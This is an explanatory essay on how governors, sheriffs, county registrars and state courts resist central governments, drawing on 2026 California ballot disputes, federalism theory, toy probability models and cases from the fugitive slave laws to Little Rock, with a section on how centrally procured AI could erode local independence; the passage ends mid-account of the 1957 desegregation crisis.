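# How governors, mayors, sheriffs and state courts resist central governments, and what centrally bought AI would change

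## What ties a local official to a place

In October 2026 the US Justice Department gave Juan Cervantes, who runs elections in Humboldt County, California, a list of 16 voters it suspected of not being citizens, and 48 hours to establish which of them were citizens. Cervantes checked the names against county records and found that several were not on Humboldt's rolls. He would not send the department more data or set any ballots aside, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *NorCal counties ignore Trump request to provide voter information, set aside ballots* (2026).

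Cervantes is a subnational official, meaning anyone who holds public office below the national level, such as a governor, mayor, sheriff or state judge. The department's letter was a central directive, which is a law, order, request or funding condition that a national government uses to try to steer such officials. Officials refuse a central directive when they decline to carry it out or help with it, whether openly, by delaying, or by withholding staff and data.

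Local officials can refuse central orders to protect rights or to violate them, and their ability to refuse comes from the same local ties in both cases. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas posted the state's National Guard at a high school in Little Rock to keep nine Black students out, defying a federal court's desegregation order. He could do so for much the same reasons that Cervantes could, because local voters had put him in office and people in the state took his orders.

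### Federal and unitary states

In federal countries, such as the United States, Germany and Brazil, a constitution divides powers between the national government and the states, and the national legislature cannot take away the states' powers by ordinary law. In unitary countries, such as France and Japan, regional and local governments hold powers that the national legislature granted and can change.

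One country can have both arrangements. An American state has a federal relationship with Washington, but its counties and cities stand to the state government roughly as French towns stand to Paris. An elected sheriff can therefore be in a strong position against Washington but a weak one against his own state government. In 2026, fifteen New York sheriffs asked a federal court to block a state law that forbids them to sign cooperation agreements with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. Wade reports in *Judge rejects New York sheriffs move to block anti-ICE law* that the judge refused because local governments do not appear to have a right to sue their parent state.

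Even strong national governments usually act through officials they did not choose, because few have enough staff to check voter rolls, run jails and register births in thousands of places. Town councils elect French mayors, who keep the civil register and conduct marriages on behalf of the state. American counties run the elections for Congress and the presidency. The Associated Press reported in February 2026 that President Trump had described the states as an "agent for the federal government" in running elections. Senator Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, disagreed, citing the Constitution.

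Even if Trump were right, an agent can still be hard to command. In *Uncooperative Federalism*, the American legal scholars Bulman-Pozen and Gerken (2009) observed that lawyers pictured states either as rivals outside the federal system or as servants and allies inside it, and rarely asked whether the servant's position was itself a source of power. They argued that a state administering a federal programme can use the authority the programme gives it to resist federal policy. One of their examples is the Patriot Act, the counter-terrorism law of 2001, which states carried out except for the parts they deemed unconstitutional. They also reached a conclusion they call counterintuitive, that weaker legal protection for state autonomy might push states into stronger dissent.

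### Open refusal, delay, withholding and lawsuits

The Justice Department sent the same demand to all 58 California counties that October, and officials responded differently. John Tuteur, the registrar of Napa County, had 42 names on his list and refused openly, saying his office was changing nothing and proceeding with the election. In rural Amador County, the clerk, Kim Grady, had four names and was waiting for state guidance, unsure whether it would come before the deadline, according to KSAT's *California election officials frustrated, rattled by DOJ demand to sequester 'noncitizen' ballots* (2026). Officials in Washington cannot tell a clerk who is unsure from one who is stalling, so delay is safer for an official than open refusal, and deliberate delay is hard to count.

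Withholding is narrower because the official denies the centre something it needs, such as a file, a jail cell or a team of deputies, but may still cooperate on everything else.

A lawsuit differs from refusal because the official asks a judge to settle the matter and will normally have to accept the ruling. San Diego County refused to set aside the ballots of 1,709 voters or hand over their personal details, and it also threatened the Department of Justice with legal action for intimidating officials and voters, as KPBS reported in *San Diego County rebuffs DOJ request to set aside alleged noncitizen ballots* (2026).

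Refusing has one advantage over suing, because the centre then has to make the next move and time may run against it. The department had already sued California and Los Angeles County over some 20,000 ballots. It lost before a district judge, an appeals panel and the Supreme Court, and moved to drop the case three days after the election. Its lawyer wrote that there would soon be no way to separate the challenged ballots from the rest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Feds move to dismiss case over 20,000 California ballots* (2026).

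### The five ties

Geographic anchoring is the set of ties to a place that let an official act independently of the central government. The five ties are local election or tenure, independent legal powers, independent revenue, staff with local roots, and independent sources of information. A central government can remove any of them, but some are much harder to remove than others.

**Local election or tenure.** County voters choose most American sheriffs, and the president cannot dismiss them. This makes sheriffs attentive to the county, though not necessarily hostile to Washington. State and local agencies now have more than 2,700 agreements to help ICE, called 287(g) agreements after a section of the immigration statute. In November 2026, voters removed some of the sheriffs who had signed them (PBS News, *Some sheriffs who signed pacts to help Trump's immigration enforcement efforts ousted*,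 2026).

A higher government cuts an official's tie to a place by taking over the power to remove that official. Under a 2025 Florida law, the governor can temporarily remove county commissioners who do not sign an immigration enforcement agreement, and all 67 counties have one. The mandate does not cover cities, but the state's attorney general threatened city officials with removal for even discussing an exit. The threats stifled every attempt to leave until Tallahassee's commission voted after the November election to reconsider its agreement, according to WLRN's *Will some Florida cities challenge Uthmeier and kill their immigration enforcement agreements?* (2026). The federal government has no power to remove county clerks and used criminal law instead. Federal prosecutors threatened charges and sent grand jury subpoenas to clerks in Los Angeles and Orange counties, as 10News reported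 in *Legal fight over 20,000 California ballots ends*.

**Own legal powers.** A detainer is a request from immigration authorities that a local jail hold a person past the release date. Nine states forbid their jails to honour detainers. In WLRN's *Byron Donalds says states must work with ICE* (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said that no federal law obliges states or localities to cooperate. The California ballot case depended partly on the same kind of power. Judge David Carter found that the government had not shown that federal law overrides the state's ballot-counting procedures, as Radcliffe reported in *Judge Denies DOJ Request to Halt Counting of California Ballots*. To cut this tie, the central government needs a valid law of higher rank. Carter's reasoning left room for Congress to pass one, since he read the Constitution as giving power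 over elections to the states and Congress, not the executive.

An American county raises its **own revenue** from property taxes, and often sales taxes, and can use it to pay its registrar and deputies whatever Washington thinks of their work. But this ties officials to the place only partly, because local budgets also depend on federal grants. The Associated Press described how the Trump administration's grant cancellations drove some mayors to ask philanthropists for help. The mayor of Allentown, Pennsylvania, defended his grants by presenting them as serving the administration's own priorities, such as job creation. A central government that can cancel a grant may never have to do so if local officials start writing their applications to match its priorities.

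**Locally rooted staff.** The people who carry out a decision in a county mostly live there. Researchers use "embeddedness" to mean the extent of an official's personal ties to the people he or she governs, through birth, residence, kinship or career. These ties can weaken resistance as well as strengthen it, because people with families nearby are easier to frighten. Tuteur said in Napa that his employees and relatives were worried about what might happen next. A central government can bypass local staff by sending its own. In early 2026, this took roughly 3,000 federal officers in the Minneapolis metropolitan area alone. Jerry Dyer, the Republican mayor of Fresno and a former police chief, told the Associated Press that he had never before seen federal forces police cities without some cooperation from the local police.

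Substitution means replacing local officials with the central government's own staff, data or machines. Its cost has been one of local officials' main protections.

**Own information.** Cervantes and his colleagues could judge the federal lists because they had lists of their own to check them against. Santa Cruz County received 81 names and found that most belonged to cancelled or inactive records, according to Scripps News' *Justice Department orders California counties to set aside ballots from suspected noncitizens*. Los Angeles County sampled its much longer list. Fewer than half of the people sampled had active registrations, and nearly three quarters had never voted. Among those whose birthplace was on file, more than a third were native-born citizens. Santa Clara County cited these figures when it declined to hand over data on 902 people, as San Jose Inside reported in *Santa Clara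 County Says It Won’t Comply with ‘Unlawful’ DOJ Request*.

The central government cuts this tie by obtaining the records. Judge Carter noted that the Justice Department had filed at least 31 lawsuits for complete voter rolls by late October 2026 and had won none of them. The department's top prosecutor in Los Angeles nonetheless wrote that the government had "obtained the registered voter list" and had told California which people it believed were noncitizens, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘This is not normal’* (2026). So the federal government already had its own data. The counties' advantage was that their records were more current, or at least that someone there had checked them.

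### Common-mode failure

Engineers protect a critical machine by duplicating it. A nuclear power station has several diesel generators, so that if one fails to start in a blackout, another can keep the cooling pumps running. This protection depends on the generators failing for separate reasons. If they all burn fuel from one contaminated supply, they stop together.

That example comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999). The commission, which regulates American reactors, uses the term "coupling factor" for whatever makes a group of components vulnerable to the same cause, such as identical hardware, a shared environment or a single maintenance procedure. In one type of incident, staff drained the day tanks of all the emergency generators at once for a chemistry test. The commission listed 131 common-cause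 events, including partial ones, and 1,346 independent failures for emergency diesel generators between 1980 and 1995.

A common-mode failure happens when several safeguards fail together because of one shared cause. (The IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure* notes that industry standards prefer "common-cause failure" and treat "common mode" as the looser term.) The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima caused one. Water flooded generators and switchboards, and every unit except Unit 6 lost all AC power, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station (NPS) Accident* (2013). The generator that kept working was air-cooled and stood in a separate building, further inland and on higher ground.

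Distance can do the same for officials. Registrars in 58 counties have different voters, budgets, lawyers and files, so a threat or mistake that sways one of them need not sway the others. In an invented example, each of the 58 has a one-in-ten chance of refusing an unlawful demand. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.9 to the power of 58, or about 0.2 per cent. If one decision settles the matter for all of them, the chance is 90 per cent. The average number of refusals is 5.8 in both cases, so the average doesn't show the difference. Even if a shared cause settles the matter for everybody only one time in ten, and they decide independently the rest of the time, the chance that nobody refuses is about 9 per cent, some forty times the independent figure.

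The arithmetic is the same whether or not the demand is lawful. With 58 officials deciding independently, at least one would almost certainly defy a desegregation order too.

A registrar who refuses protects only the voters of one county, whereas one working generator may be enough to cool a reactor. Cervantes' list had 16 names on it. Working in different places makes officials' decisions less closely linked, but the Californian officials were still not fully independent. They worked under the same state law, some looked to the state for guidance, and the head of elections in Contra Costa County told the Los Angeles Times that she was in touch with colleagues around the state as well as with her own county's lawyer.

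### Which ties would a centrally bought system touch?

Centrally procured AI means AI systems that a national government chooses, contracts for or configures, and that states or localities use in their administration. The question is which of the five ties such a system would affect, and whether enough of them would remain for an official to refuse.

Two of the ties, elections and state law, look safe at first. Buying software does not change who elects a sheriff or repeal a state's laws, though a national statute could require states to use the software. Revenue is affected if the centre pays for the system or makes grants conditional on using it. Staff and information are more exposed. If software does the work that clerks and caseworkers used to do, the centre no longer needs 3,000 officers to act without their help, and fewer people in the county can hinder it by being reluctant. If the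 county's records sit in a national system, or if the system that produced a list of suspects also checks it, an official in Cervantes' position has no independent record to compare with the list.

He might still refuse. Tehama County turned down the Justice Department partly because its letter came without a subpoena, warrant or court order, which anyone could notice without a database.

A county that buys its own AI system keeps the choice in local hands, but if its neighbours all buy the same product, they may all make the same errors without any order from the capital. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the concern that when institutions share one model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them and the benefit of having many decision-makers disappears. Raghavan has since defended monoculture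 with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They conclude that it is less of a problem than its critics suppose, and they doubt that it raises the risk of systemic exclusion, in which every institution turns the same person away. They discuss fields such as hiring, lending, medicine and criminal justice. A registrar who receives an unlawful demand is a different case, because what matters there is whether anyone in the chain can still refuse.

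## Theories of why local loyalty restrains a central government

The best-known arguments that local loyalty restrains a central government come from the *Federalist* essays, which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the proposed US Constitution. Opponents feared that the new national government would overpower the states. Hamilton and Madison answered that the states would be the stronger side, though they had an obvious interest in saying so.

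### Affection and obstruction

Hamilton argued in *Federalist, no. 17* that ambitious people want to run commerce, finance, diplomacy and war, and would gain nothing from supervising farms or settling disputes between neighbours. If they tried it anyway, the public would side with the states, because people's affections weaken with distance. A man cares more about his family than about his neighbourhood, and more about his neighbourhood than about the wider community, so he would care more about his state than about the union. State courts would strengthen this attachment, because they handled ordinary crimes and lawsuits and people could watch them protecting life and property.

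Hamilton added that the states had to govern with "uprightness and prudence", and that a much better national administration could win people's affections away from them. His claim that nobody in the capital would want to handle small local business has held up less well. The Justice Department handled such business when it asked Humboldt County about 16 voters.

Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 46*, listed ways the states could obstruct an unpopular federal measure. People might refuse to cooperate with federal officers, governors could express disapproval, and state legislatures could create legal obstacles. He expected this to cause difficulty in any state and serious difficulty in a large one. If several neighbouring states agreed, he thought the federal government would hardly be willing to confront them. He admitted that people could use the same methods against a "warrantable" (legitimate)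 measure they disliked.

Madison thought the states could resist by force as a last resort. He estimated that the country could support a federal army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, against nearly half a million militiamen under locally chosen officers. But the Constitution he was defending allowed the national government to call up those militias, and presidents have since taken command of their successor, the National Guard, over governors' objections. His argument about obstruction doesn't depend on the states having military force.

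The French writer Tocqueville, who studied the United States in the early 1830s, put more weight in *Democracy in America* on who carried out the state's decisions. He reported that in New England the state voted a tax, but the town levied and collected it. The law required every town to have a school, but the town built, paid for and supervised it. In France, by contrast, state collectors gathered local taxes.

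In a later chapter (reproduced on the website Owl Eyes), Tocqueville called townships and counties "concealed break-waters". A central government can issue a decree, but it must rely on local people whom it often cannot control to carry it out, so an oppressive law may lose much of its force. Tocqueville feared a tyrannical majority of voters. He thought freedom would soon disappear if one government could both give orders and carry them out in detail. Americans were safe from this partly because the majority had not yet discovered "the increased resources which the art of government might furnish".

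Tocqueville wrote that a township could not hold out alone against a determined government and could defend itself only if custom and public opinion were on its side.

### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Madison assumed that an ambitious federal government would alarm every state at once. Game theorists have treated getting such a united response as the main difficulty. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats policing a ruler as a coordination problem. In the simplest version, a ruler can abuse either of two groups. Resisting requires sacrifice, and it works only if both groups resist. So the ruler abuses one group and leaves the other alone, or buys it off with part of what was taken, and the second group has little reason to make that sacrifice for the first. The groups can prevent this if they agree beforehand on limits that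 both will defend, whichever group the ruler attacks.

De Figueiredo and Weingast (2005), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, applied the idea to federations. They started from a problem that the political scientist William Riker posed in 1964. A central government needs enough power to provide things like defence and stop states from shirking, but one with too much power can take over everything. In their 1997 draft, they model this as a game that repeats without a fixed end.

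In each round, every state contributes one unit to the centre, shirks, or leaves the federation. A state that shirks is caught with probability *q* and pays a fine *f*. States therefore contribute only if the expected fine, *q* × *f*, is at least the one unit they would save by shirking.

The centre then spends an amount *x* on each state. Pooling makes public goods worth more than they cost, so each unit spent is worth *θ* units to the state, where *θ* is greater than 1. A state that pays in one unit and gets back less than one unit's worth will leave, so *x* must be at least 1/*θ*.

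The centre could also cheat by keeping everything, but then the states leave and it collects nothing in later rounds. Suppose it values a unit in the next round at *δ* units today, where *δ* is below 1. Cheating brings in one unit per state, once. Honest dealing brings in 1 − *x* per state in every round, which is worth (1 − *x*)/(1 − *δ*) in total. This is at least as much as cheating brings in if *x* is no larger than *δ*.

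Any division between 1/*θ* and *δ* can therefore last. If *θ* were 1.5 and *δ* were 0.9, both invented values, the centre could spend anything from 0.67 to 0.90 of each unit of revenue on the states. At the low end it keeps a third of the revenue and the states gain nothing from belonging to the federation, while at the high end it keeps a tenth.

So far, the game allows any point in this range. If the states don't agree on how little is too little, the centre may be able to give them the lowest amount without being punished. De Figueiredo and Weingast therefore let the states vote, before play begins, on a trigger, the amount below which they will all punish the centre. The states choose *δ*, the most they can get without making it worthwhile for the centre to cheat. In real federations, a constitution can serve the same purpose by defining what counts as an encroachment.

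The draft then makes leaving harder, most obviously because the centre may use force to prevent it. The centre can now keep more, and it keeps the most from the states that would find it hardest to leave. The states are partly responsible for this, because the powers that help a central government defend them also help it punish them.

One of the draft's historical cases is the nullification crisis under President Andrew Jackson. South Carolina declared the federal tariff void in 1832. Other southern states disliked the tariff too, but none agreed that a state could cancel a federal law, and none joined in. South Carolina gave way after Congress authorised the use of force and lowered the tariff.

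A county clerk cannot secede, and the closest she can come to leaving is to refuse. The model applies to her only to the extent that her refusal leaves the centre worse off. But the point about triggers applies to clerks quite directly. Tehama County's objection, that the Justice Department had sent no court order, would make a good trigger. Officials in all 58 counties can check whether there is an order, and get the same answer, without first agreeing about immigration or election fraud. A rule against "excessive" federal interference would be much less useful, because each official would draw the line in a different place.

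States can also be too quick to punish the centre. De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007), in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, stress that a weak centre lets each region leave the common costs to the others until the federation falls apart. States that punished the centre over every disagreement would cause the same problem.

The political scientist Jenna Bednar argued in *The Robust Federation* (2009) that a federation needs several safeguards because none of them works well alone. Leaving the federation or refusing all cooperation is too drastic a response to a small or doubtful violation. Courts can deal with small violations, but they may be slow or mistaken, and they need others to enforce their rulings. Voters can remove an overreaching government if they notice and object. Political parties and the design of the national legislature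 can restrain the centre before it acts. The weaker safeguards handle minor violations, and the threat of a general breakdown remains for the worst ones.

American safeguards have proved imperfect. In 1954 the legal scholar Herbert Wechsler argued that the states were safe because they had a part in choosing Congress and the president. Bulman-Pozen (2014), in *From Sovereignty and Process to Administration and Politics*, recounts the objections that voters had been choosing senators directly for decades, and that even where Wechsler's safeguards worked, they protected regional interests rather than the powers of state governments. Larry Kramer, another legal scholar, argued that political parties protect the states instead, because members of Congress need state politicians' help to get re-elected.

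Bednar's argument is close to the engineers' case for spare generators, and it shares the weakness that the backups can fail together. A country can have all her safeguards on paper and still see them fail at once if one party wins the presidency, Congress and most of the states and has also appointed most of the judges.

### The power of the servant

Like Tocqueville, Bulman-Pozen and Gerken started from the fact that the centre needs local people to do its work. They gave three reasons why a state that runs a federal programme has power over it.

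The federal government depends on the states because it cannot dismiss them and hire enough people of its own, and its threat to do so becomes less credible as state staff gain experience. State officials also know how the system works and whom to call. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken borrow an example from Richard Schragger, who found French mayors more powerful than American ones even though French towns have less legal autonomy. The French mayors dealt constantly with the ministries, and many also held national office, while American mayors came to Washington as outsiders asking for money. Finally, state officials have divided loyalties, because they carry out federal programmes but their voters and careers are in their own states.

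Air pollution regulation provides the best evidence that a central government depends on states to carry out its laws. Under the Clean Air Act, states write plans to meet national standards, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can take over if a plan falls short. The law also required states to test vehicles' emissions. Several states refused at first to submit a testing plan, and others ran programmes that did not work. The EPA insisted on central stations that would test cars but not repair them. Although it had the legal power to take over a state's programme, it never did, because it did not have the staff. It let California's garages both test and repair cars, and when other states complained, it gave them the same choice.

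In welfare policy, states dissented more gently, without having to refuse anything. Congress let them ask for exemptions from the rules of the main programme for poor families so that they could experiment, and by 1996 forty-six states had some. Wisconsin used its exemptions to require recipients to look for work and to end their benefits after two years. It wanted to change the national programme, and in 1996 Congress adopted most of what Wisconsin and Michigan had been trying to achieve.

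The freedom of a state acting as a federal servant lies in gaps that the federal government has left open and could close, so Bulman-Pozen and Gerken do not claim that it is as secure as a sovereign. They still concluded that courts should be more accepting of commandeering, in which the federal government orders states to carry out a federal programme, because states inside a programme can fight over how it works. Hills (1998), in *The Political Economy of Cooperative Federalism*, also started from states' role in administering much federal policy, and asked what happens when they decline. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken report that he wanted to keep the rule against commandeering, since a state that can refuse will get better terms.

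The theories disagree about whether states gain more influence from helping to run federal programmes or from the right to refuse. If the central government could do the states' work itself, they would lose more of the influence they get from taking part. Had the EPA been able to test every car itself, the states would have lost their influence over the programme, though each could still have kept its own employees out of it.

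States depend on the central government too, as Maine found in 2025. After the state allowed two transgender children to compete in a sporting event, the US Department of Agriculture responded by cutting off money for programmes that feed poor children there, and the administration demanded an apology from the governor before it would pay. *Agonistic Federalism*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, cites the case and argues that the second Trump administration has used the states' reliance on shared programmes against them. The administration has also arrested or charged state and local officials, and cut services that states relied on, such as weather forecasting.

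The theory of the servant's power does not easily explain the Maine case. In the air pollution dispute, the states had leverage because the EPA wanted cleaner air and could not get it without them. A state that feeds children with federal money has no such leverage over an administration willing to let the programme stop. Local officials have this power only when the central government needs them to do the work and cares whether it gets done.

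### Parties, and local rulers worth restraining

Riker doubted that local loyalty did much to restrain a central government. In *Federalism* (1964) he argued that how centralised a federation becomes depends largely on how its parties are organised. National leaders who cannot control their party's local branches cannot control local governments either. He also denied that federalism protects freedom in general. He argued that it protects minorities that control a state, and that in the United States it had most benefited white southerners, by leaving them free to oppress Black people.

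Bulman-Pozen took the point about parties further in *Partisan Federalism* (2014), arguing that states check the federal government mainly because the party out of power in Washington governs some of them. In her other article that year, she described states as staging grounds for a national contest, whose politicians fight for people outside their borders as well as inside. On this view, a governor who defies the president may be showing loyalty to a national party, and Hamilton's rule about affection and distance explains little of that defiance.

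If she is right, states will refuse in blocs. States governed by the president's party may comply with almost anything, and the others may refuse things they would have accepted from a president of their own party. Surveys would have to measure how far sheriffs and voters behave this way. But her argument takes little away from the importance of place. Party explains why an opposition governor wants to refuse. A party without any governors could not act on that wish. A governor can, because her own state elected her, its treasury pays her staff, and the president cannot dismiss her.

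The same protections also help local rulers who abuse their own people. Edward Gibson, a political scientist, studied provinces of Argentina and Mexico, and the American South after Reconstruction, where authoritarian rule survived under a democratic national government. The rulers' main technique, which he called boundary control, was to keep local disputes local, prevent their opponents from finding allies in the capital, and make the national government deal with the province through them. National politicians often tolerated this because they needed the votes these rulers could deliver. The rulers' hold on power generally weakened when someone from outside the province intervened.

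Gibson's provincial boss has the same local ties as a clerk who resists an unlawful demand. Hamilton would have expected people's attachment to their province to keep its government honest as well as strong. But where the ruling family controls the jobs and the police, it is hard to tell whether people support the provincial government out of attachment or fear.

Such rulers sometimes extend their influence beyond their own states. *Agonistic Federalism* cites work by Jacob Grumbach, who describes American states as incubators of anti-democratic tactics. Robert Kaufman, Daniel Kelemen and Burcu Kolcak have compared federal countries in which elected leaders undermined democracy, a process that political scientists call democratic backsliding. In their view, federalism can hinder or help such leaders. States that the opposition governs give it offices, money and a public platform while it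 is out of national power, but states governed by the leader's allies can help him by weakening the opposition locally. The effect of federalism therefore depends a great deal on who governs which states when the backsliding begins.

### An illustration with five jurisdictions

Madison and Weingast want local governments to act together, while the generators in the previous section were useful because they failed separately. A small calculation with invented figures shows when acting together works better and when acting separately does.

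As with the 58 registrars, somebody is more likely to refuse an unlawful demand when jurisdictions decide independently. For example, if five jurisdictions receive the same demand and each has a 0.3 chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.7 to the power of 5, or about 0.17, when they decide independently. The chance is 0.7 when all five follow one shared decision. If the decision is shared half the time and independent the other half, the chance is the average of the two, about 0.43.

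But one refusal may not be enough to stop the centre. The table gives the chance of getting at least the number needed.

| Refusals needed | Independent decisions | Shared half the time | One shared decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Independent decisions work better when one or two refusals are enough to stop the central government, but a shared decision works better when three or more are needed. Madison assumed that a single state could not stop the federal government, so he had reason to hope that several would act in unison. Many demands, such as the one to set ballots aside, have no such threshold, because each county's refusal protects its own voters whatever other counties do. In those cases, independence makes it more likely that some voters keep their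 protection but less likely that all of them do.

The model also treats the five as equal, although one might be Los Angeles County and another have a few thousand voters. It assigns them all the same chance of refusing, even though party affiliation alone could put some near zero and others near one.

Its officials also never learn what the others have done. Real officials can check their own records, reach their own conclusions and then see who else has refused, and each refusal makes the next one easier. They can end up acting together without relying on a single decision that could go wrong for everybody. But the centre can also see who has refused. It can start with the jurisdiction least able to resist, or punish the first to refuse while the other four are still deciding.

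## Historical cases in which local refusal mattered

### Northern states and the fugitive slave laws

The US Constitution required that anyone who escaped from slavery into another state be "delivered up" to the owner, but did not name an official to do it. In 1793 Congress let slaveholders seize people who had escaped and bring them before a federal judge or a local magistrate, who could issue a certificate of removal. Northern states had few federal judges, so slaveholders depended on state magistrates, constables and jails.

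Those states also had laws, which became known as personal liberty laws, against kidnapping their free Black residents. Some went much further. According to the historian Baker in *Personal Liberty Laws*, a Pennsylvania law of 1820 threatened local magistrates with a fine of at least $500 for issuing a certificate of removal. After lobbying by Maryland, Pennsylvania replaced it in 1826 with a law that let slaveholders use state officers but did not count their own oath as proof of ownership.

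Edward Prigg, a Maryland slave-catcher, obtained a warrant under the 1826 law to seize Margaret Morgan. Her parents had been slaves, but nobody had claimed her as a slave before, and she had moved to Pennsylvania with her free husband. When the case became complicated, Prigg took her and her children to Maryland without a certificate, and a Pennsylvania grand jury indicted him for kidnapping. The two states agreed to send the dispute to the Supreme Court.

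In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Prigg and struck down Pennsylvania's law. But Justice Joseph Story's opinion reasoned that the duty to return runaways belonged to the national government, which had to carry it out through its own departments, and that the states could not "be compelled to enforce" it. This was an early form of the modern rule against commandeering.

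Massachusetts acted within a year of the Supreme Court's ruling. A slaveholder had put George Latimer, a runaway, in Boston's jail, and abolitionists pressured the sheriff until he handed Latimer back. The slaveholder had nowhere to keep him in a hostile city and agreed to sell him his freedom. In 1843 the state forbade its officers to help recover runaways and closed its jails to slaveholders. Pennsylvania followed in 1847 and Rhode Island in 1848. These states relied on their own legal powers and staff, and on the part of the ruling that favored them, though the rest had gone against them.

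Congress responded with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which shifted the job of returning runaways from local officials to federal commissioners. The commissioners could issue warrants, hold hearings without a jury and send people south. The accused could not testify. A commissioner earned ten dollars for ordering a removal and five for refusing one. Federal marshals could conscript bystanders, and anyone who helped a runaway risked six months in prison. Pinsker (2018), in *After 1850*, describes the Act as probably the greatest expansion of federal criminal law enforcement up to that time.

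The new commissioners faced pressure from the communities where they lived. Richard McAllister, the commissioner in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, boasted that he had sent back more people than any other. His church forced him out as a vestryman, and voters removed his deputies from their jobs as constables. Federal auditors also questioned his expenses, which included more than $233 for a single removal to Maryland. He resigned in 1853, and the slave-hunting operation in Harrisburg never recovered.

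In 1854, a crowd in Boston tried to free Anthony Burns, who had escaped slavery, and killed a deputy marshal. The federal government needed the army and navy to get Burns out of the city. Federal officials did not formally return anyone else from New England to slavery before the Civil War.

Massachusetts moved from withholding help to obstruction in 1855, when its legislature overrode the governor's veto and let state judges order jury trials for people whom slaveholders had seized. A slave-catcher who took the wrong person faced five years in prison. Story's opinion did not protect this law, which directly contradicted the federal Act.

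In 1857 federal marshals came to Ohio for Addison White, who had escaped slavery in Kentucky, and White and his neighbours drove them off. When the marshals arrested some of the neighbours, an Ohio sheriff tried to arrest the marshals, which was about as far as a local official could go. They beat him and his men, but Ohio officers later detained some of the marshals. Governor Salmon Chase and President James Buchanan then met secretly in Washington and agreed to drop all the charges on both sides. White stayed free, and the people of his town helped to pay his owner.

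### Wisconsin and *Ableman v. Booth*

The longest legal fight began in Milwaukee in March 1854, when a crowd broke into the jail and freed Joshua Glover, who escaped to Canada. A federal commissioner jailed Sherman Booth, an antislavery newspaper editor, for helping Glover escape. Booth asked a justice of the Wisconsin Supreme Court for a writ of habeas corpus, which orders a jailer to bring a prisoner to court and justify the detention. The justice ordered the federal marshal, Stephen Ableman, to release Booth, and Ableman complied.

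The full state court agreed in July 1854 that the Fugitive Slave Act was unconstitutional. *The Booth Cases*, edited by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints an excerpt in which Chief Justice Whiton objected that the commissioners were not proper judges and that the Act denied people a jury. A free resident of Wisconsin could be enslaved on evidence that a distant court had taken in his absence. Justice Crawford dissented because he thought the US Supreme Court had already settled whether Congress could legislate on the subject. Wisconsin's voters removed him the following April.

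When Ableman appealed, the Wisconsin court's clerk sent the record to the US Supreme Court as usual. In January 1855 a federal jury convicted Booth, and the judge sentenced him to a month in prison and a $1,000 fine. The Wisconsin court released him again within two weeks. When the federal government appealed this time, the state judges told their clerk to send nothing and to leave the appeal out of the court's records.

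Wisconsin refused to send the U.S. Supreme Court its record in the Booth case, but it acted too late to keep the record from Washington. According to the Court's opinion in *Ableman v. Booth and United States v. Booth*, the Attorney General already had a copy certified by the state court's clerk. The justices waited for the original until March 1857 and then agreed to use the copy. The refusal delayed the case for nearly two years but did not stop it.

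In 1859 Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that no state judge could free a federal prisoner. He reasoned that if Wisconsin had this power, every other state would have it too, for every federal crime, including tax offences, and the same act could be a crime in one state and praiseworthy in the next. His argument does not depend on slavery, since a state court sympathetic to segregation could have used the same power.

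The state legislature passed a resolution nullifying the decision, and voters narrowly elected Booth's former lawyer, Byron Paine, to the state court, but neither helped Booth much. The court split evenly when he asked for another writ, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Ableman v. Booth (1859)*, and federal officers jailed him in the federal Custom House. Armed men broke him out, but officers recaptured him, and he stayed in prison long past his thirty-day sentence because he would not pay the fine. President Buchanan pardoned Booth in March 1861, on his last day in office.

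So Wisconsin lost its legal case, and Booth spent months in prison. Glover was never recaptured.

Historians disagree about how well the 1850 Fugitive Slave Act worked. Stanley Campbell, who made the standard count in 1970, found only nineteen successful rescues and concluded that the authorities enforced the law far more often than people resisted it. Most of the few hundred runaways he identified were returned to slavery. Pinsker answers that Campbell counted the wrong things. The commissioners held only about 125 hearings in eleven years, while records from antislavery committees in Philadelphia, New York and Boston document more than 1,250 successful escapes. He estimates that a runaway who reached the North was at least ten times as likely to stay free as to be caught.

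That estimate probably captures the scale of the law's failure, but it doesn't show how much of that failure state officials caused. The committees that hid runaways were private, and many of their members were Black residents acting at great personal risk. Distance also mattered. Between 1855 and 1861, nearly three quarters of official returns took place across the river between Ohio and Kentucky, although Ohio had an antislavery governor for much of that time and a personal liberty law from 1857.

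When South Carolina seceded in December 1860, its declaration accused fourteen other states of refusing to meet their constitutional obligations and cited their statutes as proof. South Carolina had itself defied federal law in 1832, when it nullified a tariff.

### Southern officials against school desegregation

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court ruled that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. Little Rock's school board soon adopted a plan to comply. Arkansas then amended its constitution to require state officials to oppose *Brown* by every legal means, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *Cooper v. Aaron*. The state government overruled the school board, which was the more local body.

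Governor Orval Faubus declared an emergency in September 1957 and placed the National Guard around Central High School, saying he wanted to prevent mob violence. The school board asked a federal judge for instructions, and he ordered it to go ahead with desegregation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cooper v. Aaron (Little Rock School case)*. President Eisenhower met Faubus and suggested that he leave the Guard in place but order it to keep the peace. Faubus seemed to agree, but after he returned home and a federal court ordered him to stop blocking the students, he withdrew the Guard altogether.

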